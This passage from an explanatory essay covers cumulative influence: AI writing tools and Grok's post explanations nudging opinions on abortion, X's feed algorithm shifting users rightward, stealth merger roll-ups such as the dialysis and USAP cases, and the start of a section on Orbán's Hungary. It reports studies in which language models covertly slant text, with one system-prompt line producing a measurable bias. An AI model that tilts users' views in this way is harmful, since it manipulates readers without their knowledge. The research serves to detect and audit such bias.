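At a stubbornness of 0.5 there is no amplification, and the final shift is slightly smaller than the one-off bias. Even very pliable people cannot move past the tool's neutral point of 0.8.

In the model, the shift fades once the platform withdraws the tool. With stubbornness at 0.2, it shrinks by a fifth in each round, so about half is gone after three. LinkedIn withdrew its rewriting button in 2026. Like the controller in the Lorenz model, an actor would have to keep intervening or use the shift before it faded, for example to win a close referendum. An average of 0.55 doesn't translate directly into votes, though, and in a lopsided contest the shift probably wouldn't change the result.

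The model may be too optimistic about the public. It assumes that a tool affects readers but not the writer's own opinion, whereas the experiments found that writers' opinions shift too. It also holds people's initial opinions fixed. If people came to regard an edited opinion as their own, the change could outlast the tool.

### The network simulation

The formula assumes a simplified network and a simple tool, so Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran more realistic simulations. They placed invented users, with invented opinions, in a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users and 1.7 million links, and estimated the tool's edits from rewrites by Gemma-3-12b. Some users had the tool edit everything they posted, and the others never used it. Each simulation ran for 100 rounds.

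In one set of runs, 40% of the users started in favour of abortion and 60% against. Without the tool, average opinion stayed on the "against" side. As more users adopted the tool, the average moved towards "in favour". The average also stabilised, even when some individuals kept changing their minds. Networks from Facebook and Google Plus gave similar results.

With 60% of users on the tool, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias, the largest ratio among the settings the researchers tried. Large ratios occur only when people give little weight to their first opinions. The absolute shift was greatest when the population was almost evenly split and the tool favoured the smaller side.

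Nobody has measured how stubborn real users are on these topics, and their stubbornness surely differs between abortion and school uniforms. The simulation also leaves out news, campaigns and other things that change people's minds. It supports the claim that a network can amplify a small bias, but it does not estimate how LinkedIn's button affected anyone's opinions.

### X's "Explain this post" button

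A company that wanted to use such a tool would need some control over which way it leans. Tsirtsis and colleagues looked for evidence of this control on X, where users can ask Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to explain a post. X has published the instructions Grok receives for this task. The researchers gave Grok the same instructions through xAI's developer interface, with 39 posts in favour of abortion rights and 39 against. Grok produced three claims about each post in each of five runs, for a total of 1,170 claims. Another language model, GPT-5.4, classified each claim as pro-choice, pro-life or neutral.

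For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most claims supported the post and only 4% opposed it. After adjusting for repeated measurements of the same posts, the researchers estimated that Grok was about 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with a 95% credible interval from 9 to 38 points. They call this difference the support bias. Grok was also 4 points more likely to contradict a pro-choice post.

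The instructions contain four guidelines on what makes a good answer. The researchers removed each in turn and ran the test again. Most of the bias came from one line: "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective." ("Based" is internet slang for unafraid to hold unpopular opinions.) This line raised the support bias by 0.20, and without it neither bias was statistically significant.

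This is good evidence that one sentence, applied to every explanation, can shift a tool's slant on a political topic. Someone could easily do this deliberately. When Tsirtsis and colleagues told Gemma to adopt a conservative viewpoint, its lean in favour of abortion weakened and, with more conservative instructions, reversed.

The audit does not show that X wanted a pro-life tilt. The line never mentions abortion, and whoever wrote it may have had no view on the topic. The audit tested only 2016 posts about abortion, and it measured what Grok wrote, not what readers came to believe.

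Even so, the researchers could delete the suspect line, run everything again and compare the results, which investigators of a seeded storm could not do. This test was possible only because X had published its instructions.

### What could cancel the push

The strongest check on a biased tool may be another tool with the opposite bias. In the worked example, if half the users switched to an equally strong tool with a neutral point of 0.2, the average opinion would not move. Biases may already offset each other like this on abortion, where the rewriting models leaned in favour and Grok's explanations leaned against. But having several suppliers does not guarantee opposing biases. The rewriting models came from American, European and Chinese companies and still shared most of their leanings, perhaps because they had learned from much of the same text. That similarity is also a reason to doubt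 that any one company planned the leanings.

Language models also tend to go along with their users, which makes it harder to use them to push everyone's opinions the same way. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) had 266 people debate a controversial topic with a chatbot or read a fixed statement about it. The participants barely changed their opinions, while the chatbot moved towards theirs. Jakesch and colleagues' assistant also began to follow writers who argued firmly for the other side, so they had to insert a hidden reminder before the writer's latest sentence. An actor can evidently overcome this tendency, but a tool that nobody has deliberately biased may move towards its users' views.

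The debate results also suggest that open argument can be easier to resist than a suggestion in the middle of a sentence. But Tsirtsis and colleagues cite other studies which found that conversations with AI do persuade people, so the question remains open.

People who distrust a tool may stop using it, or discount posts that look machine-written. The failed warnings suggest that distrust does little to protect someone who keeps using the tool. Nobody has tested whether distrust would lead enough people to stop using it.

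*GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (Grisold and Schneider, October 2026) simulates groups in which people consult an AI adviser between conversations. The researchers ran 50,000 discussions of 50 controversial statements, with language models playing both the people and the adviser. Each simulated person rated a statement from 1 to 5, heard from a contact and the adviser, and then rated it again, for seven rounds. The researchers compared the final ratings with those from discussions without an adviser.

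| Instructions to the AI adviser | Average difference in final rating, mixed groups |
|---|---|
| Be neutral, with no information about the user | 0.069 |
| Disagree, knowing the user's last answer | 0.098 |
| Disagree, with no information about the user | 0.123 |
| Disagree, knowing the user's profile | 0.211 |

The differences are small on a five-point scale. The measure ignores direction, so random differences cannot cancel out and probably account for part of each result. The comparisons between rows are more informative. An adviser that knew the user's characteristics, such as religion, had much more effect than one that did not, so a platform with detailed profiles may influence users more with each intervention. A neutral adviser had almost twice as much effect in groups of similar people (0.123) as in mixed ones. Grisold and Schneider think the adviser drew similar people away from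 the extreme views they would otherwise have reinforced in one another.

This study is a weak test of the network model. Its results fit the model in that the effect of an AI depends on the people around the user. But its AI adviser disagrees with everybody, which pushes opponents in opposite directions, so the study cannot show whether a push in one direction accumulates. Grisold and Schneider say the main limitation is that the people in the study are also language models. A convincing test would give real users of a platform tools with different biases and track their contacts' opinions as well as their own. Nobody has yet run a field experiment on these tools like the one on X's feed described in the next section.

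### European law

Tsirtsis and colleagues also concluded that European Union law probably would not stop a platform from using a biased tool. The EU's AI Act has strict rules for systems intended to influence elections or voting, but a button for improving posts has no such declared purpose. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", but the researchers doubt that a slight lean in edited text would qualify, because the Act's examples concern illegal, false or discriminatory content. The duty to label AI-generated text applies only when somebody publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, and it exempts text that a person has reviewed and taken editorial responsibility for.

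The Digital Services Act comes closer, because it deals with the combined effects of a service. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce risks, including harm to civic discourse and elections. A court would probably want proof that biased edits cause such harm, but so far there is only the indirect evidence described here.

Better evidence would have to come from the platforms' own data. The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers the right to access it, but Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that the EU can enforce its rules against companies that oppose them. They cite a report that every platform had dropped a separate voluntary commitment to help fund an independent body to give researchers access to data.

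## The ranking of posts on X

Researchers who cannot get a platform's internal data can sometimes experiment with its settings instead. In 2023 X let users choose between two feeds. The "Following" feed showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. In the "For you" feed, an algorithm reordered those posts, hid some and added posts from other accounts. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues worked without X's participation, paying people to use one feed or the other for seven weeks and then comparing their opinions.

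### Switching the algorithm on and off

The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, and each was randomly assigned a feed. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey in July 2023, 4,965 also completed the second.

At the start, 76% of participants were using the algorithmic feed, X's default. The study therefore amounts to two experiments. One measured the effect of switching the algorithm on for the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, and the other measured the effect of switching it off for the 3,759 who began on the algorithmic feed. Both used people who kept their old feed as the comparison group.

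The table gives the effects in standard deviations. For the political attitudes, a positive number means a move to the right.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on (95% confidence interval) | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| All attitudes to policy and current news | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | 0.02 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | 0.04 |
| Belief that the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00 |
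| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | 0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Engagement with X | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 |

A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone in the middle of the range of opinion past about 5% of the other participants. Switching the algorithm off had no statistically significant effects. Switching it on or off didn't change which party people identified with, or their affective polarisation (how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than the other). The shift to the right seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats barely moved, but the sample was too small to compare these groups reliably.

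About 85% of participants said they kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Among those who let a browser extension record their feeds, 89% were on their assigned feed. People who had to change feeds dropped out about two percentage points more often than those who didn't. Gauthier and colleagues recalculated the results under extreme assumptions about who had left and concluded that dropout did not explain the results.

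The extension also recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. A language model labelled 17.1% of the posts in the algorithmic feed as conservative, compared with 14.6% in the chronological feed. The share of liberal posts was only about one percentage point higher in the algorithmic feed, though liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones in both feeds. The mix of authors differed more. News organisations supplied 27% of the posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the algorithmic one, while the share from political activists rose from 22% to 27%. Few users would notice two or three extra conservative posts in every hundred, so each ranking decision was negligible on its own.

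### Why switching off may not undo the effect

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm has a lasting effect because it shows users posts by conservative activists, and users follow some of those activists. The activists' posts then appear in the chronological feed too, so switching the algorithm off no longer removes them.

The evidence for this comes from smaller samples. Only 2,387 participants let the researchers see which accounts they followed, and 556 of these had begun on the chronological feed. Among those 556, 11.7% of the people who switched to the algorithm followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't. The difference of 3.7 percentage points has an interval from 0.5 to 7.0 and amounts to about ten people. Switching the algorithm on had no significant effect on whether people followed liberal accounts or news outlets. Switching it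 off did not significantly change whom people followed.

A more direct test used the 599 people who ran the extension at the end of the study. The extension recorded both their chronological and algorithmic feeds, whichever one they had been using, so the researchers could check what people who had switched to the algorithm would see if they went back. Conservative accounts supplied 9.0 percentage points more of the posts in these people's chronological feeds than in those of people who had stayed on the chronological feed (interval 2.6 to 15.5). No such difference existed before the experiment. But if a quarter of the 599 began on the chronological feed, as in the full sample, this estimate is based on only about 150 people.

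This is fairly good evidence that the algorithm changes whom people follow, but weaker evidence that the new follows hold people's opinions in place. Nobody in the study switched the algorithm on and later off again, so the researchers infer persistence from people who were already using it when the study began. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated on average than this group, and may also have reacted differently to the algorithm. Reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics gave similar results, but could not correct for differences in personality. Users can also unfollow an account at any time, so any lasting effect depends on their keeping the new follows.

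### The Meta and re-ranking experiments

Before this study, the best-known experiment on feed algorithms had found no measurable change in users' political attitudes over three months. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to give some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed during the 2020 election. The sample was about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs school where Guess works. The chronological feed showed people more political content and more material from untrustworthy sources, and they spent much less time on the platforms.

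Guess and colleagues tested only switching an algorithm off, which had no measurable effect on X either, so the two studies are consistent. The Meta result has two possible explanations. Facebook's algorithm may have changed people's opinions earlier, through accounts they still followed, or it may never have pushed opinion in a consistent direction, leaving nothing to undo. Switching the algorithm on for people who had not been using it would help to separate these explanations, but the Meta experiment had no such group.

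According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), the researchers suggested that three months might be too short to find an effect, and that participants' friends still had algorithmic feeds. X's algorithm produced an effect in seven weeks, so a short study can find one. The point about friends applies to both experiments. Each changed the feeds of scattered individuals, so it mostly missed any effect that builds up as people influence one another.

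A third experiment did change affective polarisation. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to re-rank the X feeds of 1,256 Americans during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model picked out posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The extension moved these posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. Separate control groups kept their normal feeds.

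After a week, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale (interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder (interval 0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to roughly three years of the long-run change in American partisan feeling. About three quarters of the participants noticed no change in their experience of X.

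This is consistent with the null result for affective polarisation on X, because the treatments differed. The re-ranking cut exposure to hostile posts by 91%, whereas choosing between X's two feeds changes many things at once, some of which may offset others. An owner who targets one kind of post can apparently change feelings that the standard algorithm does not affect. How long the change lasts is unknown. The re-ranking also affected anger and sadness while people were scrolling, but those effects had disappeared by the final survey.

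### From seven weeks to years

One of the researchers behind the X experiment told PsyPost (2026) that the effects were small by the usual conventions, but that they had appeared in only seven weeks, while people have used algorithmic feeds for years. A seven-week experiment can't show whether the shift would repeat. If users did shift by another 0.12 standard deviations every seven weeks, the total would be about 0.9 in a year and about 4.5 in five years. By then nearly every user would be further to the right than almost anyone was at the start.

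The experiment's data are evidence against this. If the effect kept growing at that rate, people who had been on the algorithm all along should have been far to the right of those who had just spent seven weeks on it, but they weren't.

| Opinion at the end of the study | Stayed on the chronological feed | Switched to the algorithm | Stayed on the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of policy priorities that Republicans favour | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% |
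| Considered the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% |
| Unfavourable to Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% |

The two groups on the algorithm had almost the same opinions. They had chosen different feeds before the study, so this comparison is not randomised, and X may have changed the algorithm over the years. Still, the comparison suggests that most of the effect comes early and then levels off. This is compatible with a ratchet, because once someone follows the activists they like, more recommendations may have little further effect.

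The longest field experiment on feed ranking also found no sign that effects grow steadily over time. For six months around the 2024 election, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, randomly assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, most of which aimed to reduce polarisation. On average, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations and narrowed the gap in users' warmth toward the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. That is no larger than the effect Piccardi and colleagues found after one week, although the rankings differed and the browser extension worked only on desktop computers. Stray and colleagues suspect that their effects had already levelled off. They also expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because users would influence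 one another and authors would adapt what they post.

Multiplying can also underestimate the effect. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) estimates how a 2016 algorithm change that favoured posts from friends and family affected the political share of people's feeds. It finds no significant change for two years, then a rise that reached 9.1% after four. The study measures what people saw, not what they believed, and its baseline is a forecast from data before the change. Over four years, other events could easily have caused differences from the forecast that this method would attribute to the algorithm.

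Television provides better evidence on long exposure. In *Bias in Cable News* (2017), the economists Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu used the fact that Fox News has different channel numbers in different parts of the United States. People watch a channel slightly more when its number is low, and the number should have nothing to do with their politics. They estimated that watching Fox for 2.5 extra minutes a week raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 percentage points among viewers who watched more because of the channel number.

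Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model in which people choose what to watch and their ideology shifts as a result. In this model, removing Fox News from cable would have lowered the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.46 percentage points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. They attribute the growth to a larger audience and an increasingly conservative slant, so it does not show that a constant level of influence adds up over time.

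The 0.3-point estimate assumes that cable companies did not give Fox low channel numbers in places that were already turning Republican. Channel numbers were unrelated to the local characteristics that predict viewing and voting, which supports this assumption. The larger figures also assume that the effect on people who watch a few extra minutes carries over to regular viewers, and that the model correctly predicts what those viewers would have watched without Fox. I trust the direction of these figures more than their size.

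Even so, they suggest that a slanted outlet can change votes if it has years and a growing audience. It is therefore only mildly reassuring that partisanship on X did not change after seven weeks. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

The feed's possible reach is easier to estimate. Belén Laspra, a philosopher quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), cites a survey in which 21% of American adults said they used X. If the algorithm had raised opposition to the Trump investigations by 5.5 percentage points among all these users, as it did among the experiment's participants, it would have changed the opinion of about 1.2% of adults. The true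 figure is probably lower, because many users are less active than the participants. A shift of that size in votes could settle a close election, but the experiment did not measure votes.

### What the owner chose

X's owner can change the ranking, the default feed and the instructions for Grok's explanations of posts without telling anyone, and Gauthier and colleagues could not rule out changes during their study. They show what the algorithm did in the summer of 2023, but not that Elon Musk, who had bought the company the previous year, wanted it to move users to the right.

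The slant could be a by-product of ranking posts by how much attention they attract. Posts in the algorithmic feed had almost five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist also quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, thinks the algorithm promotes engaging political content, which in this setting happened to be more conservative. An earlier study that Gauthier and colleagues cite found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content well before Musk took over. But an owner who finds a slant convenient can leave it alone, and the effect on users would be the same as if the owner had created it deliberately.

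Comparing X's algorithm with a chronological feed measures the total effect of ranking, including whatever follows from the pursuit of engagement. To isolate a deliberate push by the owner, researchers would need to compare X's actual ranking with one designed only to maximise engagement, which outsiders cannot easily reconstruct. They can watch for sudden changes instead. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes automated accounts that browse both of X's feeds and record how often each kind of content appears. If the slant of the algorithmic feed jumped overnight while the chronological feed stayed the same, the most likely cause would be a change to the algorithm, though the reason for the change would still be unknown.

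## Buying a market one small firm at a time

A company can also gain control of a market through a serial acquisition, or roll-up, in which it buys many rivals, often in deals so small that none attracts attention. Unlike a shift in opinion, which may fade, a purchase lasts unless someone forces the buyer to sell the firm, although new competitors may open. Each purchase also makes the buyer larger, so the effects add up. Whether a roll-up succeeds therefore depends mostly on whether anyone responds, whether new competitors win the customers back, and whether a court can undo the deals.

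### Deals the government doesn't hear about

The economist Thomas Wollmann recounts in *How to Get Away with Merger* that American companies used to merge with rivals quietly, hoping that by the time the government noticed, their operations would be too entangled to separate. Congress responded to these "midnight mergers" in 1976 with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, which requires companies to report large deals to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice and wait for a review before completing them.

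According to Mondaq's *FTC Ups HSR Act Thresholds in 2026 Annual Update* (2026), since 17 February 2026 the law has required notice of a deal only if it is worth more than $535.5 million, or if it is worth more than $133.9 million and the parties are above a certain size. A deal that does not require notice can still be illegal, but the agencies have to find out about it themselves.

The threshold applies to the buyer's total holdings after the deal, as Morrison Foerster's *FTC Announces Updated HSR Filing Thresholds for 2026* (2026) explains, so a company can't avoid it by buying one firm in two halves. But purchases from unrelated owners count separately, so the company can buy ten firms from ten such owners without reaching the threshold if each deal is small enough.

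Some companies seem to shape their deals to stay below the reporting threshold. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, a study of American deals from 2001 to 2019, found 28% to 45% more deals than expected just under the threshold. It found no such cluster at other prices, or in industries that never have to report, such as hotels.

In July 2026 two medical device makers, Edwards Lifesciences and Genesis MedTech, agreed to pay a record $12 million over one such deal, according to Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Healthcare Quarterly Update Q3 2026* (2026). Edwards had agreed to buy a Genesis subsidiary for $115 million, plus possible later payments, when the threshold was $119.5 million, and to invest $25 million in Genesis itself. The FTC alleged that this was a single deal. Two agreements between the same companies are much easier to connect than ten purchases from different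 owners over ten years, and a small clinic that sells for a few million dollars falls below the threshold without any special structuring.

### How ten small purchases add up

Economists often measure the concentration of a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, while ten equal firms score 10 × 10² = 1,000. If a firm with share *a* buys one with share *b*, the index rises by

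(*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*² = 2*ab*

Suppose one firm has 10% of a market and thirty rivals have 3% each. The firm buys ten of the rivals, one at a time, and keeps all their customers.

| Purchase | Buyer's share afterwards | Rise in the index | Total rise so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 13% | 60 | 60 |
| 3rd | 19% | 96 | 234 |
| 4th | 22% | 114 | 348 |
| 6th | 28% | 150 | 630 |
| 7th | 31% | 168 | 798 |
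| 10th | 40% | 222 | 1,410 |

The ten rivals are the same size, but buying the last one raises the index almost four times as much as buying the first, because the buyer has grown by then.

The FTC and the Department of Justice use their joint 2023 Merger Guidelines to decide which deals to challenge. They presume that a merger harms competition if it creates a firm with more than 30% of the market and raises the index by more than 100, though the companies can try to rebut the presumption with evidence. In the example, the seventh purchase is the first to meet both conditions, and by then the buyer has almost tripled its share. The agencies also presume harm if a merger raises the index by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800. That never happens in the example, because the index starts at 370 and ends at 1,780.

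Buying even smaller rivals would delay the presumption further. If each rival had 1% of the market, each purchase would raise the index by twice the buyer's share, so the increase wouldn't exceed 100 points until the buyer already held 51%.

The agencies can apply these tests only to deals they know about. If all the firms in the example were together worth $1 billion, a 3% rival would cost about $30 million, so the buyer would not have to report even the tenth purchase.

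The Trump administration has kept the merger guidelines it inherited from the Biden administration. The FTC's chairman confirmed this in a staff memo, Ferguson's *Merger Guidelines* (2025), and the leadership of the Justice Department's antitrust division did the same, according to WilmerHale's *Here to Stay?* (2025). Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a review of the third quarter of 2026, still cites them as the current standard. The guidelines describe how the agencies intend to act and do not bind the courts.

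### Stealth consolidation

In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) used an abrupt increase in the notification threshold in 2001 to test whether the exemption changes what companies do. Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors rose sharply. He attributed almost all of the rise to companies taking advantage of the weaker scrutiny.

Truth on the Market's *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* objected that the study showed more mergers but did not show harm to competition. The criticism was fair, because the study counted deals and investigations, and a merger between competitors can leave customers no worse off. Wollmann's later work on dialysis measures what happened to customers.

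Dialysis replaces the work of failed kidneys. Patients need it several times a week, so they choose among clinics near home. A local market may have only two clinics, each worth $3 to $5 million, and if one buys the other, it has a monopoly. For most of the years Wollmann studied, a company could buy a rival chain of a dozen or more clinics without telling the FTC.

His data cover about 4,000 changes of clinic ownership between 1996 and 2017. Companies had to report only about half of them. The FTC prevented around 300 by filing complaints and negotiating divestitures, in which the buyer gives up some of the clinics. Wollmann used patient numbers at nearby clinics to predict how much each acquisition would raise the local index. He then compared how often the FTC had required a divestiture.

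The FTC almost never intervened when a reported acquisition barely altered the local market, but it required divestitures in nearly 90% of reported acquisitions that would have created a highly concentrated one. It almost never intervened in exempt acquisitions, even when they created a monopoly. Other things being equal, exemption reduced the likelihood of enforcement by about 90%.

Medicare, the public health insurance programme, sets most dialysis prices, so clinics compete for patients mainly on quality. Wollmann therefore compared patients' health before and after the acquisitions, adjusting for how ill they were initially. After exempt acquisitions that raised the local index by more than about 500 points, survival rates fell by 2 percentage points relative to other acquisitions, from a base of 86%, and hospitalisation rates rose by 4 points, from a base of 64%.

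This evidence is strong for a study without random assignment. Health outcomes were stable in the years before the acquisitions, so the buyers probably had not just picked clinics already getting worse. The results also fit two earlier studies that Wollmann cites. One used a different method and found that local market power reduces the quality of dialysis. The other found no link between predicted concentration and quality in mergers between national chains, which were large enough for the FTC to review. That is what one would expect if the FTC had removed the harmful parts of those mergers.

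Wollmann also built a model to estimate what would have happened if companies had had to report every dialysis merger in the period. He puts the benefits at about $2.1 billion and the cost to the government at $10 million. The benefit estimate depends on the dollar value given to a year of life and on the assumption that the FTC would have treated the exempt mergers as it treated the reported ones. The cost estimate leaves out what companies would have spent on reporting. But the estimated benefits are about 200 times the estimated cost, so these figures would have to be very wrong for the costs to exceed the benefits.

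The study's main limitation on the question of accumulation is that it compares individual acquisitions, not whole series. A purchase that turns two competing clinics into a monopoly is small in dollars, but it matters to patients because it changes the local outcome at once, even though the FTC does not notice it. Whether a buyer must notify the FTC depends on the price, while the harm depends on local market share, so a buyer can use that gap in one town after another. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, calls it an open question how much harm small mergers do in other industries.

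### The U.S. Anesthesia Partners case

The best-known lawsuit over a series of purchases began in September 2023, when the FTC sued U.S. Anesthesia Partners (USAP) and Welsh, Carson, Anderson & Stowe, the private equity firm that created it. The FTC alleged that over about a decade they had bought nearly every large anesthesia practice in Texas, starting in Houston. They acquired more than a dozen practices with about 1,000 doctors and 750 nurses, according to *FTC Settles Case Against Anesthesia Company* (2026), a Reuters report in Insurance Journal.

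The FTC claimed that prices rose after each additional purchase because insurers could no longer easily do without USAP. In a 2026 statement, it put the cost at tens of millions of dollars a year compared with before USAP existed. *FTC: Evidence too strong to toss USAP antitrust case*, from Becker's ASC, reported that the FTC's evidence included an insurer's account of rate increases and an email that said "Cha-ching!"

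The FTC also alleged that some independent groups let USAP bill for their work at its own higher rates, and that a potential competitor had agreed to stay out of USAP's territory. Such agreements could raise prices without USAP buying any practices, so even if an overcharge were proven, the roll-up would not account for all of it.

USAP denied wrongdoing. In its first motion to dismiss, it argued that the FTC had misdescribed the Texas anesthesia market, according to Becker's ASC's *US Anesthesia Partners files to dismiss monopoly lawsuit*. The FTC counts only anesthesia in hospitals, because a hospital patient can't get it from an outpatient surgery centre. If a broader definition doubled the size of the market, and neither the buyer nor the target did any business in the added half, both their shares would halve and the rise in the index would fall by three quarters.

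In February 2026 USAP asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on the ground that the FTC had no evidence of harm to competition, as Perlman (2026) reported in *Anesthesia Group Looks To End FTC Rollup Suit*. The court never ruled on that motion. The case has gone as follows:

- In May 2024 the trial judge dismissed Welsh Carson, which by then held only a minority stake, but let the case against USAP continue. An appeals court threw out USAP's early appeal a few months later, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. U.S. Anesthesia Partners, Inc. et al*.
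- In January 2025 Welsh Carson settled with the FTC anyway. It agreed to limit its involvement in USAP and to give notice of certain future acquisitions, as Becker's ASC explains in *FTC settles antitrust case against US Anesthesia Partners’ parent company*.
- In April 2026 the FTC and USAP announced a preliminary settlement, which they expected to take 180 days to carry out, according to the FTC's *Joint Motion to Stay Litigation* (2026).
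- In May the judge paused the case until 18 November 2026 and set aside USAP's motion without deciding it, in an *Order Granting Joint Motion to Stay Litigation* (2026).

The terms are confidential. The FTC said they would restore a competitive market if USAP fully carried them out, and that it would return to court if USAP did not. In *USAP Reaches Agreement in Principle with Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the company said any final settlement would involve no admission of fault.

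A proposed class action by patients continues. On 30 September 2026 a judge dismissed their claims about surgery centres but kept those about hospitals (Koenig, *Patients' Texas Anesthesia Rollup Suit Trimmed*, 2026). The patients' lawyers say the trial is due in January 2028 (Gibbs & Bruns, *USAP Antitrust Case Update*, 2026). No court has yet decided whether the purchases broke the law or raised prices.

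A settlement that restores competition would show that others can undo a roll-up. But the FTC sued only after about a decade of alleged purchases, and took more than two and a half years to reach a preliminary settlement. If its allegations are right, USAP charged the higher prices throughout, and the settlement would not necessarily require it to pay that money back.

### Judging the purchases together

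The Department of Justice's *Guideline 8*, part of the 2023 Merger Guidelines, allows the US antitrust agencies to examine a whole series of acquisitions instead of only the latest one. A firm that follows an anticompetitive pattern or strategy of buying businesses in the same or related lines may violate the Clayton Act, the main American law on mergers. The agencies can treat the series as part of a trend towards concentration in the industry, or apply their ordinary tests to all the acquisitions together.

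Applying the tests to the whole series can catch purchases that are too small to trigger them individually. If the buyer in the example reached 40% through thirty purchases of 1% each, no single deal would raise the index by more than 78, but together they would raise it by 1,470. The agencies can also intervene earlier. They look at a buyer's history and strategic incentives, as the National Law Review's *US Antitrust Agencies Release 2023 Merger Guidelines* notes. A written plan to buy ten rivals could therefore count against the third purchase, when the buyer still has less than 20% of the market.

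But the agencies can't judge a series of deals unless they know it exists. Wollmann points out that nobody keeps a central record of American mergers, so the full extent of stealth consolidation is unknown. The FTC recently expanded the form that companies fill in for large deals, but a Texas court struck down the change, and the government's appeal is on hold until 31 December 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Companies Affected by Massive Mergers*. Even under the longer form, companies would not have had to report exempt deals. Several states, including California, New York and Illinois, now have their own notification rules for healthcare deals. Some takeover and international rules also add up a series of steps automatically.

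The usual defense of roll-ups is that many small mergers make firms more efficient. Small medical practices can share billing staff, software and cover for night shifts, and a doctor who wants to retire may have no other buyer. USAP says its clinicians share quality data and use it to improve care across its network. The Mercatus Center's *Decoding the 2023 FTC and DOJ Merger Guidelines* warns that uncertainty about the new rules will probably lead companies to abandon mergers that would have helped competition. A long list of purchases does not refute any of this, since a buyer that runs clinics better would also want to buy many of them.

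The most useful evidence comes from comparing purchases of local rivals with purchases in places where the buyer did not already operate. Both kinds of purchase should bring savings from shared billing or better management, but only buying a local rival removes a competitor. If prices rise or quality falls mainly where the buyer and the target used to compete, lost competition is the likelier cause. Wollmann's dialysis study makes nearly this comparison, and quality fell where the acquisitions had removed the most competition.

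Investigators can also look at the remaining rivals. If the buyer has become more efficient and cuts its prices or improves its service, rivals should lose customers or have to do the same. If competition has weakened, they can raise their prices too. Rising prices alone are weaker evidence, because wages or the cost of care may have gone up everywhere. Investigators therefore need to compare prices with those in similar towns without a roll-up. Internal messages can show what a buyer hoped to gain from a deal, but they don't establish why prices later rose.

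Another important check is whether new competitors enter. If doctors can leave and open a practice across the street, the buyer has to keep buying practices to hold its share, and its gains shrink over time. If contracts or the need for a large staff prevent this, the gains last. All these comparisons need several years of data after the purchases, and the longer the agencies wait for that data, the harder it is to separate the firms again.

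## Hungary under Viktor Orbán, 2010 to 2026

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, governed Hungary from 2010 until it lost the election of April 2026. It replaced the constitution, redesigned the electoral system and put loyalists in charge of the courts and most public bodies. It made most of these changes through published laws, whereas a company can hide a roll-up by keeping each deal small. Other parties could see its power growing but failed to stop it for sixteen years. The new government is finding out how much of Fidesz's changes it can undo.

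### The main steps

In April 2010 Fidesz won 52.7% of the list vote. The electoral system at the time favoured the largest party, so Fidesz got 263 of 386 seats, or 68%. Hungary's parliament has a single chamber, and two thirds of its members can change the constitution. Every later step depended on this majority.

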